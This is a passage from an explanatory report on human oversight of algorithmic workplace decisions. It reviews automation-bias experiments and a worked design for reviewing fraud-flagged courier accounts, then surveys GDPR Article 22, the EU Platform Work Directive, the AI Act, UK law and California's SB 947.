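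Because the four candidates were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing someone worse, and participants with a minute for each CV had little reason not to let it break the tie. The experiment therefore shows how a group can lose out through choices that each look reasonable, but it doesn't show that people would approve an obviously mistaken rejection. Most participants were not professional recruiters, but hiring experience made no clear difference.

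According to the University of Washington's summary, bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious racial associations. None of the individual comparisons in the paper was statistically significant, so this is only a trend and a weak reason to buy bias training.

Professionals were less likely to follow the software in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but its bias still affected their choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a small loan to repay.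 The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned the "generic" group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

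The professionals followed both systems to the same extent, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against both women and Italians. Yet when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow software algorithm aversion, and report observing no automation bias.

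The two experiments found different levels of deference to AI, perhaps because one used equally qualified candidates and the other paid professionals for good choices. But reviewers in both failed to filter out the bias. A reviewer who distrusts software in general will reject some good recommendations and accept some bad ones, which doesn't help the people the software treats unfairly. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

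### Whether people and AI decide better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a manager does under human approval.

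Whether adding a person to an AI improved accuracy depended on which of them was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

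Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers questions. They found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. More capable models have not solved this problem, and may make it more common by outperforming people at more tasks.

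A platform shouldn't abolish its reviewers because of these averages, since some mistakes do more harm than others. Closing every flagged account gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who caught 40 of the 100 wrong flags but mistakenly cleared 45 thieves would get 895 right. She would still produce a gain of €360,000, because a wrongful closure does much more harm than keeping a thief.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across experiments, but it suggests dividing the work between them. For example, software can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of deliveries, while a person checks whether the map shows the door in the right place.

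### Green's argument that oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Because the policies assume they can, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer when anyone objects. The requirement gives the public a false sense of security and helps agencies and software vendors avoid accountability. The reviewer may also take the blame, as a moral crumple zone.

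Employers can use a reviewer in the same way. Suppose couriers protest that the fraud software closes too many innocent people's accounts. The platform hires someone to approve each closure, gives her two minutes per file and announces that a human now makes every decision. The protest fades, although 95 of the 100 innocent couriers still lose their accounts. Without the reviewer, the platform might have had to fix the software.

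Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its planned human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically. An employer has no electorate, but a works council or union could play a similar role if it had the power to refuse approval.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism. It notes the irony that organisations often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then appoint people to catch the AI's mistakes. But it describes the evidence as mixed and asks what conditions would make oversight effective. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, also sets out claims that oversight can reduce bias and error and make identifiable people accountable for a system.

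The experiments also differ from the job that a good employer could create. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute per CV, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw the same facts about applicants as the software did. Neither experiment tested a manager who had 90 minutes, a building plan and the courier's phone number. The evidence against quick approval is therefore much stronger than the evidence against careful investigation.

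Abolishing review also wouldn't necessarily make employers abandon bad software. If the platform kept the software and dismissed the reviewer, Ines would lose the small chance she had. Green's proposal avoids this problem because it allows human oversight as long as the organisation proves that it works. An employer that wants to rely on its reviewers should accept the same burden of proof and ask what evidence supports each part of their job.

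### Competence and authority

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as usually either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. A delivery platform needs both kinds of knowledge. A former courier knows how long it takes to find a door in a new block of flats, and a technical specialist knows that location data becomes less accurate between tall buildings. One person can learn enough of both to recognise when to ask a colleague.

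Expertise alone does not prevent automation bias, as the radiologists showed, and Green doubts that training can overcome it. A lecture on the dangers of trusting software would probably achieve little. It seems more promising to have new reviewers decide old cases and then show them what investigators found. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right.

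It is just as important that the reviewer has the authority to keep an account open, impose a shorter suspension or ask for more evidence without first getting permission. This hardly needs an experiment to confirm, because a reviewer who cannot reverse a flag cannot prevent a suspension. The EDPS gives the example of the grades that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, assigned by algorithm in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

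### What the reviewer does with a file

The platform could organise each review in this order:

1. The manager sees the complaints, photographs, location trace and order history, along with a map from a different supplier. The fraud score and the proposal stay hidden.
2. She writes down what she thinks happened and what would change her mind.
3. She tells the courier what the allegation is and asks for an explanation.
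4. She looks at the score and proposal, and explains any disagreement with them.
5. She decides, gives her reasons and tells the courier herself.

In Ines's case, the second map would probably settle the matter in the first few minutes. If it didn't, she could say which entrance she had used.

The bird and hotel experiments give only indirect support for showing the manager evidence that the software lacked. They suggest that people contribute most where they are already better than the AI. The platform can learn which extra evidence is useful by recording which facts led the manager to correctly reverse a decision.

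Green cites research that supports having overseers form a view before they see the system's recommendation. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, explain why the order might matter. An overseer can assess a system only if her judgement is at least partly independent of it, and she loses some of that independence when she thinks in the system's terms.

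The manager would still know that the software had flagged the courier, because she would only receive files on flagged couriers. The platform could reduce the influence of this knowledge by mixing in a few files on couriers the software had cleared. It needs to check some of those anyway, in case the software is clearing thieves.

Showing the manager the proposal at the fourth step protects against the opposite mistake, ignoring software that is often right. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study lost money that way. If the proposal lists a fifth missing order that she overlooked, she should change her mind.

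The case for contacting the courier rests more on respect and individual examples, such as Lucy M. in Texas, than on experiments. The manager should ask every courier the same opening questions and record which facts she learned from the answers, so that a courier's accent or charm has less influence.

### Protecting reviewers who disagree

Some pressure on reviewers comes from loyalty to their employer. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made decisions. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. If a platform tells its managers that fraud is its biggest problem this year, they may close more accounts without anyone ordering them to.

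The platform should forbid anyone to consider how many flags a reviewer has reversed when appraising her work, and she should not report to the person responsible for meeting fraud targets. If the platform wants to move her to another job after a disputed case, someone outside that chain of command should have to agree. The platform should also require equally detailed reasons for approving a flag and for reversing one, because otherwise approving is the quickest way to avoid paperwork.

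The interviewees also asked for better guidance on when to override AI, and the 21% figure could serve as that guidance. A manager who thinks there is a one in four chance that Ines is innocent should keep her account open, and the platform should promise in writing not to blame the manager if Ines turns out to be a thief. The manager has to be more certain when a mistake could do more harm. If keeping a dangerous driver would cause €100,000 of harm, as assumed earlier, the manager should be about 87% sure that the flag is wrong before letting the driver back on the road.

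These protections are hard to test, because a firm that punishes disagreement is unlikely to invite researchers to observe. An employer can at least compare the later pay, promotions and departures of reviewers who reversed many flags with those of reviewers who reversed few. This comparison will cover only a small number of reviewers, so worker representatives should also be able to speak to reviewers in confidence.

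### From repeated errors to a corrected system

Clearing Ines does not correct the map, so the reviewer's report has to reach someone who is responsible for fixing it.

Faas and colleagues studied what happens to overseers when this connection is weak. For three months they followed eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors called the work tedious and "like a chore". After six weeks, their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. They were also unsure what standard to apply, and one noticed judging something to be a problem in one conversation but not in another.

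The researchers then improved the tutors' software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive feedback on their comments. They also used the comments to change the assistant's instructions, but only once. Most tutors then felt more competent at the task, but they remained uncertain whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing connection between overseers' interventions and the system's later behaviour.

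Eight computer science tutors checking study help are a small and unusual sample. But if people get bored reviewing five conversations a week, a manager who reads four fraud files every day may well get bored too.

The platform could ask reviewers to choose a cause for every reversal, such as a wrong map, a malicious customer or a shared phone. If three reversals in a month had the same cause, a named engineer would have to investigate within a week. The engineer would correct the fault, reopen every earlier closure it might have affected, and tell the reviewers what had changed. In Ines's case, the engineer would correct the entrance on the map and recheck every courier whom customers in that building had accused. On the assumed costs, finding one more innocent courier this way is worth €15,000, which would pay for 375 hours of an employee's time at €40 an hour.

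### Staffing 1,000 reviews

If the manager's time costs €40 an hour, a €60 review lasts 90 minutes. She might spend 35 minutes on the evidence, 10 writing down her first view, 25 talking to the courier, and 20 comparing the proposal with her first view and giving her reasons. Reviewing 1,000 flags a year takes 1,500 hours. At four flags per working day, that is six hours a day, or slightly less than one full-time job.

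The platform shouldn't give all the reviews to one person. Nobody could cover for her when she was ill, and nobody else could hear couriers' appeals. The tutors' experience suggests that she would also get bored. Five managers could each spend about six hours a week on reviews and the rest of their time on other work with couriers.

Cutting the review to 30 minutes would save €40,000 a year. This is less than the harm of three wrongful closures, so the cut would be a mistake if it made managers miss even three more of the 100 innocent couriers. No experiment described here tested how much accuracy reviewers lose with less time; Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes. The platform could measure this by setting a shorter time limit for randomly chosen test files.

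It might also consider a second review of every approved closure. The careful reviewer leaves 895 closures in place, 40 of them wrong. Reviewing all 895 again would cost €53,700, and a colleague who also mistakenly cleared 5% of the thieves would add €171,000 of harm. To justify this, she would have to catch at least 15 of the 40 errors, all of which a careful person has already missed. A second opinion probably makes more sense when the first reviewer is unsure.

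The platform also needs a rule for busy weeks. If 40 flags arrive on one day, the managers have 60 hours of reviewing to do, and they will be tempted to skim. The software should never close an account permanently just because a deadline has passed without a decision. Until someone has read the file, the platform can keep the account open if the accusation is theft, or suspend the driver with pay if it is dangerous driving.

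### Why the reversal rate proves nothing by itself

The reversal rate is easy to calculate, but a higher rate doesn't prove that a reviewer does better work. The careful reviewer reverses 105 of the 1,000 flags, or 10.5%, and the reviewer who approves almost everything reverses 14, or 1.4%. Someone who reversed 10.5% of the flags at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reversals | Reviewer who approves almost everything |
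|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong flags caught, out of 100 | 60 | 10.5 on average | 5 |
| Correct flags reversed, out of 900 | 45 | 94.5 on average | 9 |
| Net result | €660,000 gain | €280,500 loss | €21,000 loss |

A quota for reversals would encourage managers to clear couriers regardless of what their files contained. A manager who was short of her target in December, for example, could meet it by clearing the next few couriers she reviewed.

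The reversal rate is more useful once the platform knows roughly what share of flags are wrong. Suppose investigators spend six hours on each of 100 randomly chosen flags, at a cost of €24,000, and find that ten are wrong. The true error rate is then probably between about 5% and 18%. If it is 10%, a reviewer who reverses 1.4% of flags catches at most 14% of the wrong ones, even if all her reversals are right. A low reversal rate is therefore alarming when the error rate is known to be high, though raising it wouldn't be enough to show that review works.

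### Testing reviewers on cases with known answers

A better test is to give reviewers old files for which investigators have established the truth. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as signal detection, the study of how well people tell a real signal from noise. This approach separately measures how often a reviewer catches wrong flags and how often she reverses correct ones.

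Suppose reviewers read 40 files of couriers who turned out to be innocent, and catch 24 of the errors. Their detection rate is 60%. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.15

The true rate is therefore probably between 45% and 75%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, or 160.

A much smaller test is enough to detect token review. In a test with ten known errors, a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors will find at least three about 99% of the time, while one who normally catches 5% will do so about 1% of the time.

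The test must include correct flags too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing everything. The rate at which reviewers wrongly reverse correct flags needs careful measurement because real work contains so many of them. An increase in that rate from 5% to 6% would add €36,000 of harm a year, while catching 61% of wrong flags instead of 60% would prevent only €15,000. The platform could use 160 correct flags alongside the 40 wrong ones. If reviewers reversed eight of the 160, the rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At 90 minutes each, the 200 files would take 300 hours to review and cost €12,000.

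With five managers sharing the test, each would see only eight of the wrong flags. That is far too few to compare managers, so the platform should use the result only to judge the arrangement as a whole. The managers should know that test files exist but not which ones they are, because people read more carefully when they know someone is watching. Nobody should phone the courier about an old case, so the file needs to include a record of what the courier said at the time. The manager who first handled the case should not receive it again.

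If one flag in ten is wrong, finding 40 wrong flags takes about 400 thorough investigations, or four years at 100 a year. The platform can start sooner with errors found through appeals, but somebody already noticed these mistakes, so they are probably easier to spot than average and may make reviewers look better than they are.

This method doesn't work for group bias in hiring, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. An employer can instead borrow the design of Wilson and colleagues' experiment. It gives some recruiters a ranking that deliberately favours one group, gives others no ranking, and compares whom they choose from the same invented CVs. If the recruiters follow the ranking, they are not correcting its bias, and the employer has to correct the ranking itself.

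In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast tests like these with checklists. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training and have a stop button. Completing it takes little effort, but an employer could tick every box while its reviewers missed almost every error. Testing gives better evidence but takes time and expertise that a small firm may not have, and the results may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing when checklist results are unclear.

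A firm that dismisses five people a year will never have enough cases for useful statistics of its own. It could have two managers decide each case without seeing the software's proposal or each other's view, then discuss any disagreement. It could also ask the vendor for test files with known answers. A vendor that cannot supply any probably doesn't know how well people can supervise its product.

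### Signs of token review

Worker representatives and regulators rarely have access to test results, but they can ask for records of how reviewers work. None of the following signs is conclusive. For example, a quick decision may be right if the courier has admitted everything.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers decide most files within a few minutes | Lower the number of files per person and find out which evidence they skip |
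| Reviewers reverse far fewer flags than a random sample shows to be wrong | Give them at least ten known errors and ask what discourages them from disagreeing |
| Their reasons repeat the software's wording | Hide the proposal until they have written down their own view |
| They never open the photographs, map or courier's reply | Put these first and the score last |
| Only reversals need a written reason or a senior manager's signature | Require the same for approvals |
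| Reviewers can only close the account or leave it open | Let them suspend, warn or ask for more evidence |
| Accounts close automatically when a deadline passes | Make a human decision necessary for every permanent closure |
| Reviewers who often disagree lose bonuses or leave the job | Remove reversals from appraisals and let worker representatives investigate |
| The same error returns month after month | Name an engineer who must fix it and reopen earlier cases |
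| The manager cannot explain a closure without reading from the screen | Suspend the closure and have someone else decide the case afresh |

Some employers will not be able to afford these changes. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated. A platform in this position should tell couriers that its decisions are automated, and stop using the software to close accounts permanently until it can pay someone to investigate.

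## What the law requires of employers

A delivery platform in the European Union that automatically closes accounts is probably breaking the law, even if it tells couriers that the closures are automated. EU law has restricted automated decisions about people since the 1990s, and newer laws in Europe and California deal specifically with dismissal or account closure. The laws differ in when a person has to act and in what a worker can do if the employer does not comply.

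### From a French privacy law to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The protests that followed led to a data protection law in January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involve assessing human behaviour, so it would apply to closing Daniel's account for theft but not to correcting a night worker's pay. Courts could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile, while public bodies and private firms could use a profile but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

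Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive spread the idea across Europe. It gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them. The article's first example of what such processing might evaluate was performance at work.

The European Commission gave two main reasons. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them, and cannot do so when a powerful institution decides from their "data shadow". This is an argument about respect and procedural justice, and it would apply even if the data were accurate. In 1992 the Commission added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This argument concerns automation bias and the loss of answerability.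 As a workplace example, the Commission said that an employer should not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.

The word "solely" suits the first reason better than the second. An employer can say that a decision was not solely automated even if the person involved deferred to the machine.

Like the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which it replaced in 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 generally bans such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and the preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Automation must be more than convenient to count as necessary, and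 workers can rarely refuse consent freely when their employer wants it. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the worker state their case, contest the decision and have a person intervene on request.

### How courts recognise a symbolic human

In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

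The best-known workplace test of this standard is a case against Uber. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued the company in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only raised alerts, that a risk team in Kraków investigated them, and that two members of the team had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and the drivers had had no chance to be heard.

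Under the ruling, an employer that relies on human approval has the burden of showing what its reviewers did. A second reviewer's approval adds nothing if neither reviewer examined the case. On the same day, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work and set fares. It did not accept trade secrets as a reason to leave drivers without an explanation.

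In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a different way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say that its staff made the decision, and the agency, which alone knew how the score was calculated, would owe the applicant nothing.

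By the same reasoning, a firm that sells fraud scores to delivery platforms may be making the decision about Ines, even if a manager at the platform clicks the button. Workday's defence in California, that it made none of the disputed decisions, would be weaker in Europe. The court did not consider a score that an employer calculates for its own managers, but it would be strange if a platform could escape the rule by building the software itself.

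In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a formula is not enough. It may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Ines, for example, could learn that the flag would have disappeared if the map had put the door on the other side of the building.

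Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under this article.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an employer could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have made the necessity requirement much weaker. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop the change.

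The amendments are not yet law, so as of December 2026 employers must still follow Article 22 in its original form. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and expect the European Parliament to agree its own in February. The two sides can begin to negotiate only after that.

### Account closures under the Platform Work Directive

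The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) goes further for people who find work through an app. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, and it probably also applies when a platform leaves an account open but stops offering orders.

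This is close to what respect for the worker requires, since the platform must have a person close even Daniel's account. Software may still clear a courier by itself, because the article requires a person only for harmful decisions.

The directive is stricter than the ethical argument in one way, because it requires a person to decide whether to suspend a dangerous driver, even if the platform keeps paying the driver. A ride-hailing platform therefore needs someone on duty overnight, and it can no longer suspend a driver automatically for a day and review the decision only if the driver asks.

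Article 10(5) doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision, so a platform might argue that a click is enough. Article 10(2) makes that argument harder, because it requires enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. It also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. This would help a manager whose boss criticised her after she reversed many of the software's flags, though she would still have to show that the reversals were the reason.

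Article 11 adds an explanation and a review. A platform must provide:

- a written statement of reasons for closing an account, no later than the day the closure takes effect
- a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts and reasons
- a reasoned written reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review
- a correction if the decision infringed the worker's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible

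These duties support answerability and the worker's chance to be heard, though the directive does not require a hearing before the closure. Article 10(5) protects some self-employed workers who cannot use Article 11 because they count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. They have to rely on that regulation's rules about reasons and complaints.

Other articles require platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, including effects on equal treatment, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. They must disclose the grounds for closing accounts and the main factors their systems use, with the relative importance of each. Representatives can bring in an expert before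 a platform introduces or substantially changes a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Platforms must also let workers contact each other privately, which could help Ines discover that other couriers had trouble with the same building.

The directive requires an evaluation only every two years, which is weak aggregate oversight. At 1,000 flags a year, 2,000 couriers could face account closure between evaluations. A platform that wants to catch a faulty map has to check far more often.

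### Few countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. At the deadline, the Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver, counted those three and Lithuania. Lithuania may have finished in the final days, or the two organisations may have judged its law differently. Either way, at least 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline.

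According to 444, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented some of the provisions, and about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch found that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers.

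The delay matters to couriers because a worker normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the government passes a law to implement it. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a worker harmed by the delay may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither is a quick way to get an account reopened. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies throughout the EU, so the Amsterdam ruling gives courts reason to disregard token human approval even in countries that have not implemented the directive.

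### The AI Act's duties for ordinary employers

For most employees, who do not work for platforms, the main new law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which treats several uses of AI at work as high-risk. These include filtering applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The Act covers less software than the GDPR, because a simple program that follows rules written entirely by people doesn't count as AI. If a firm's software dismisses anyone who is late three times, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply but the AI Act probably won't.

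The duties fall on both the developer and the employer. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, monitor its performance, and keep its logs for at least six months.

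These rules do not require a person to make each decision. The Act justifies oversight mainly as a way to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer that showed its oversight controlled those risks could therefore satisfy the Act even if a guilty worker had nobody to talk to. Article 86 partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

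Employers were originally due to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties remain, including the requirement for competent overseers. The Act largely exempts systems already in use by the start date unless their design is significantly changed, so an employer that buys screening software in 2027 could avoid many of the duties for years.

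The amendment softened a more general duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a sufficient level. Another change may help applicants and workers more. Employers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, not only high-risk ones, if this is strictly necessary. They can therefore no longer cite the AI Act as a reason not to check a shortlist for racial bias.

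The EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies whether or not a human reviews the result.

### Britain allows automation with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

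The definition looks demanding, but a British employer that doesn't meet it faces milder consequences than one in the EU. It may now make most of its significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells the worker, lets them respond, and offers human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. The stricter earlier rule, a ban with exceptions, survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

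This shift suits a utilitarian who trusts the software and expects workers with a good case to complain, but it gives less protection to workers who never ask for a review. Employees may still have a claim under ordinary unfair dismissal law, where it matters whether the employer investigated and followed a fair procedure. Many couriers have no such claim because they are self-employed.

### California's first bill and the governor's veto

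California's legislature first tried to regulate "robo bosses" with SB 7, which it passed in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill covered almost every employment decision, from hiring to job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would usually have had to give notice before using an automated system.

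Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the later bill, quotes his message. Newsom accepted that unregulated systems can harm workers, but objected to requiring notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to banning the use of customer ratings as the main input. These utilitarian objections have some force for decisions about rosters, but much less for dismissals.

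The sponsors returned with SB 947, a narrower bill. In June 2026 it still covered contractors and deactivation, and required a human reviewer to investigate independently. Business groups told the committee that it would burden low-risk uses and expose small employers to costly lawsuits. Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The legislature then narrowed it again. According to the California State Senate, the final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, and the bill's union sponsor urged Newsom to protect "the dignity of work". He signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

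### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

The final law, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies to discipline and dismissal but not to hiring, pay or scheduling. It creates three situations:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
2. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee that it did so.
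3. An employer for which the output is only a minor factor has neither of these duties.

The law does not define "primarily", and the National Law Review expects that courts will have to settle its meaning. A manager might receive a list of ten low-scoring warehouse workers and dismiss nine of them after reading their files. She may sincerely believe that she based her decision on the files, even though she opened them only because of the list. Employers have an obvious reason to describe their software as one factor among many.

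Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a decision, the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The employer must then show that it did not primarily rely on the system, or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. It therefore needs records of what its managers considered. The clause still refers to a "deactivation decision", apparently left over from an earlier version that protected gig workers.

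Corroboration is weaker than the independent investigation in the June bill. The reviewer can use personnel files, evaluations, witness interviews or samples of work, but may instead use the data that produced the output. Rechecking that data will catch a wrong sum or a file that belongs to someone else, but may not catch a misleading fact. If Ines were an employee in California, a reviewer could look at the same map, see the same 80-metre gap and corroborate the flag. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

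The notice must be a separate document in plain language. It must state that the employer primarily relied on a system and that a person corroborated the result, and it must name someone the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. But the employer gives the notice when it announces the decision, so the employee may learn about the system too late to influence the outcome. The law mainly serves the argument from error. It gives the employee someone to question but does not require a hearing before the dismissal.

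### Who can use SB 947, and what they can win

SB 947 protects only employees, which another National Law Review article (2026) describes as a carve-out for gig workers. A 2020 ballot measure lets platforms treat most app-based drivers and couriers in California as independent contractors, so the law does not protect the people most likely to lose their work to software. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

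The penalty for a violation is $500. If a proper review costs $60, an employer that expects to pay the penalty in fewer than 12% of cases would save money by skipping every review. State officials can make skipping reviews riskier by asking a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) also lists reinstatement among the remedies available to the state's Labor Commissioner.

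Employees cannot sue under SB 947 for their own lost wages, because legislators removed that right from an earlier version of the bill. They may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but most of that money goes to the state. From a utilitarian point of view this is a poor design, since the worker bears most of the harm but has little reason to sue.

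### California's privacy rules reach contractors too

The California Privacy Protection Agency has its own rules on automated decisions, and businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027, six months before SB 947 takes effect. The rules apply to companies with more than roughly $27 million in annual revenue and to some that handle a great deal of personal data. They cover decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, suspension and dismissal, for independent contractors as well as employees.

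These rules apply if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a company needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of human involvement is better than SB 947's because it requires the reviewer to consider relevant information beyond the software's output.

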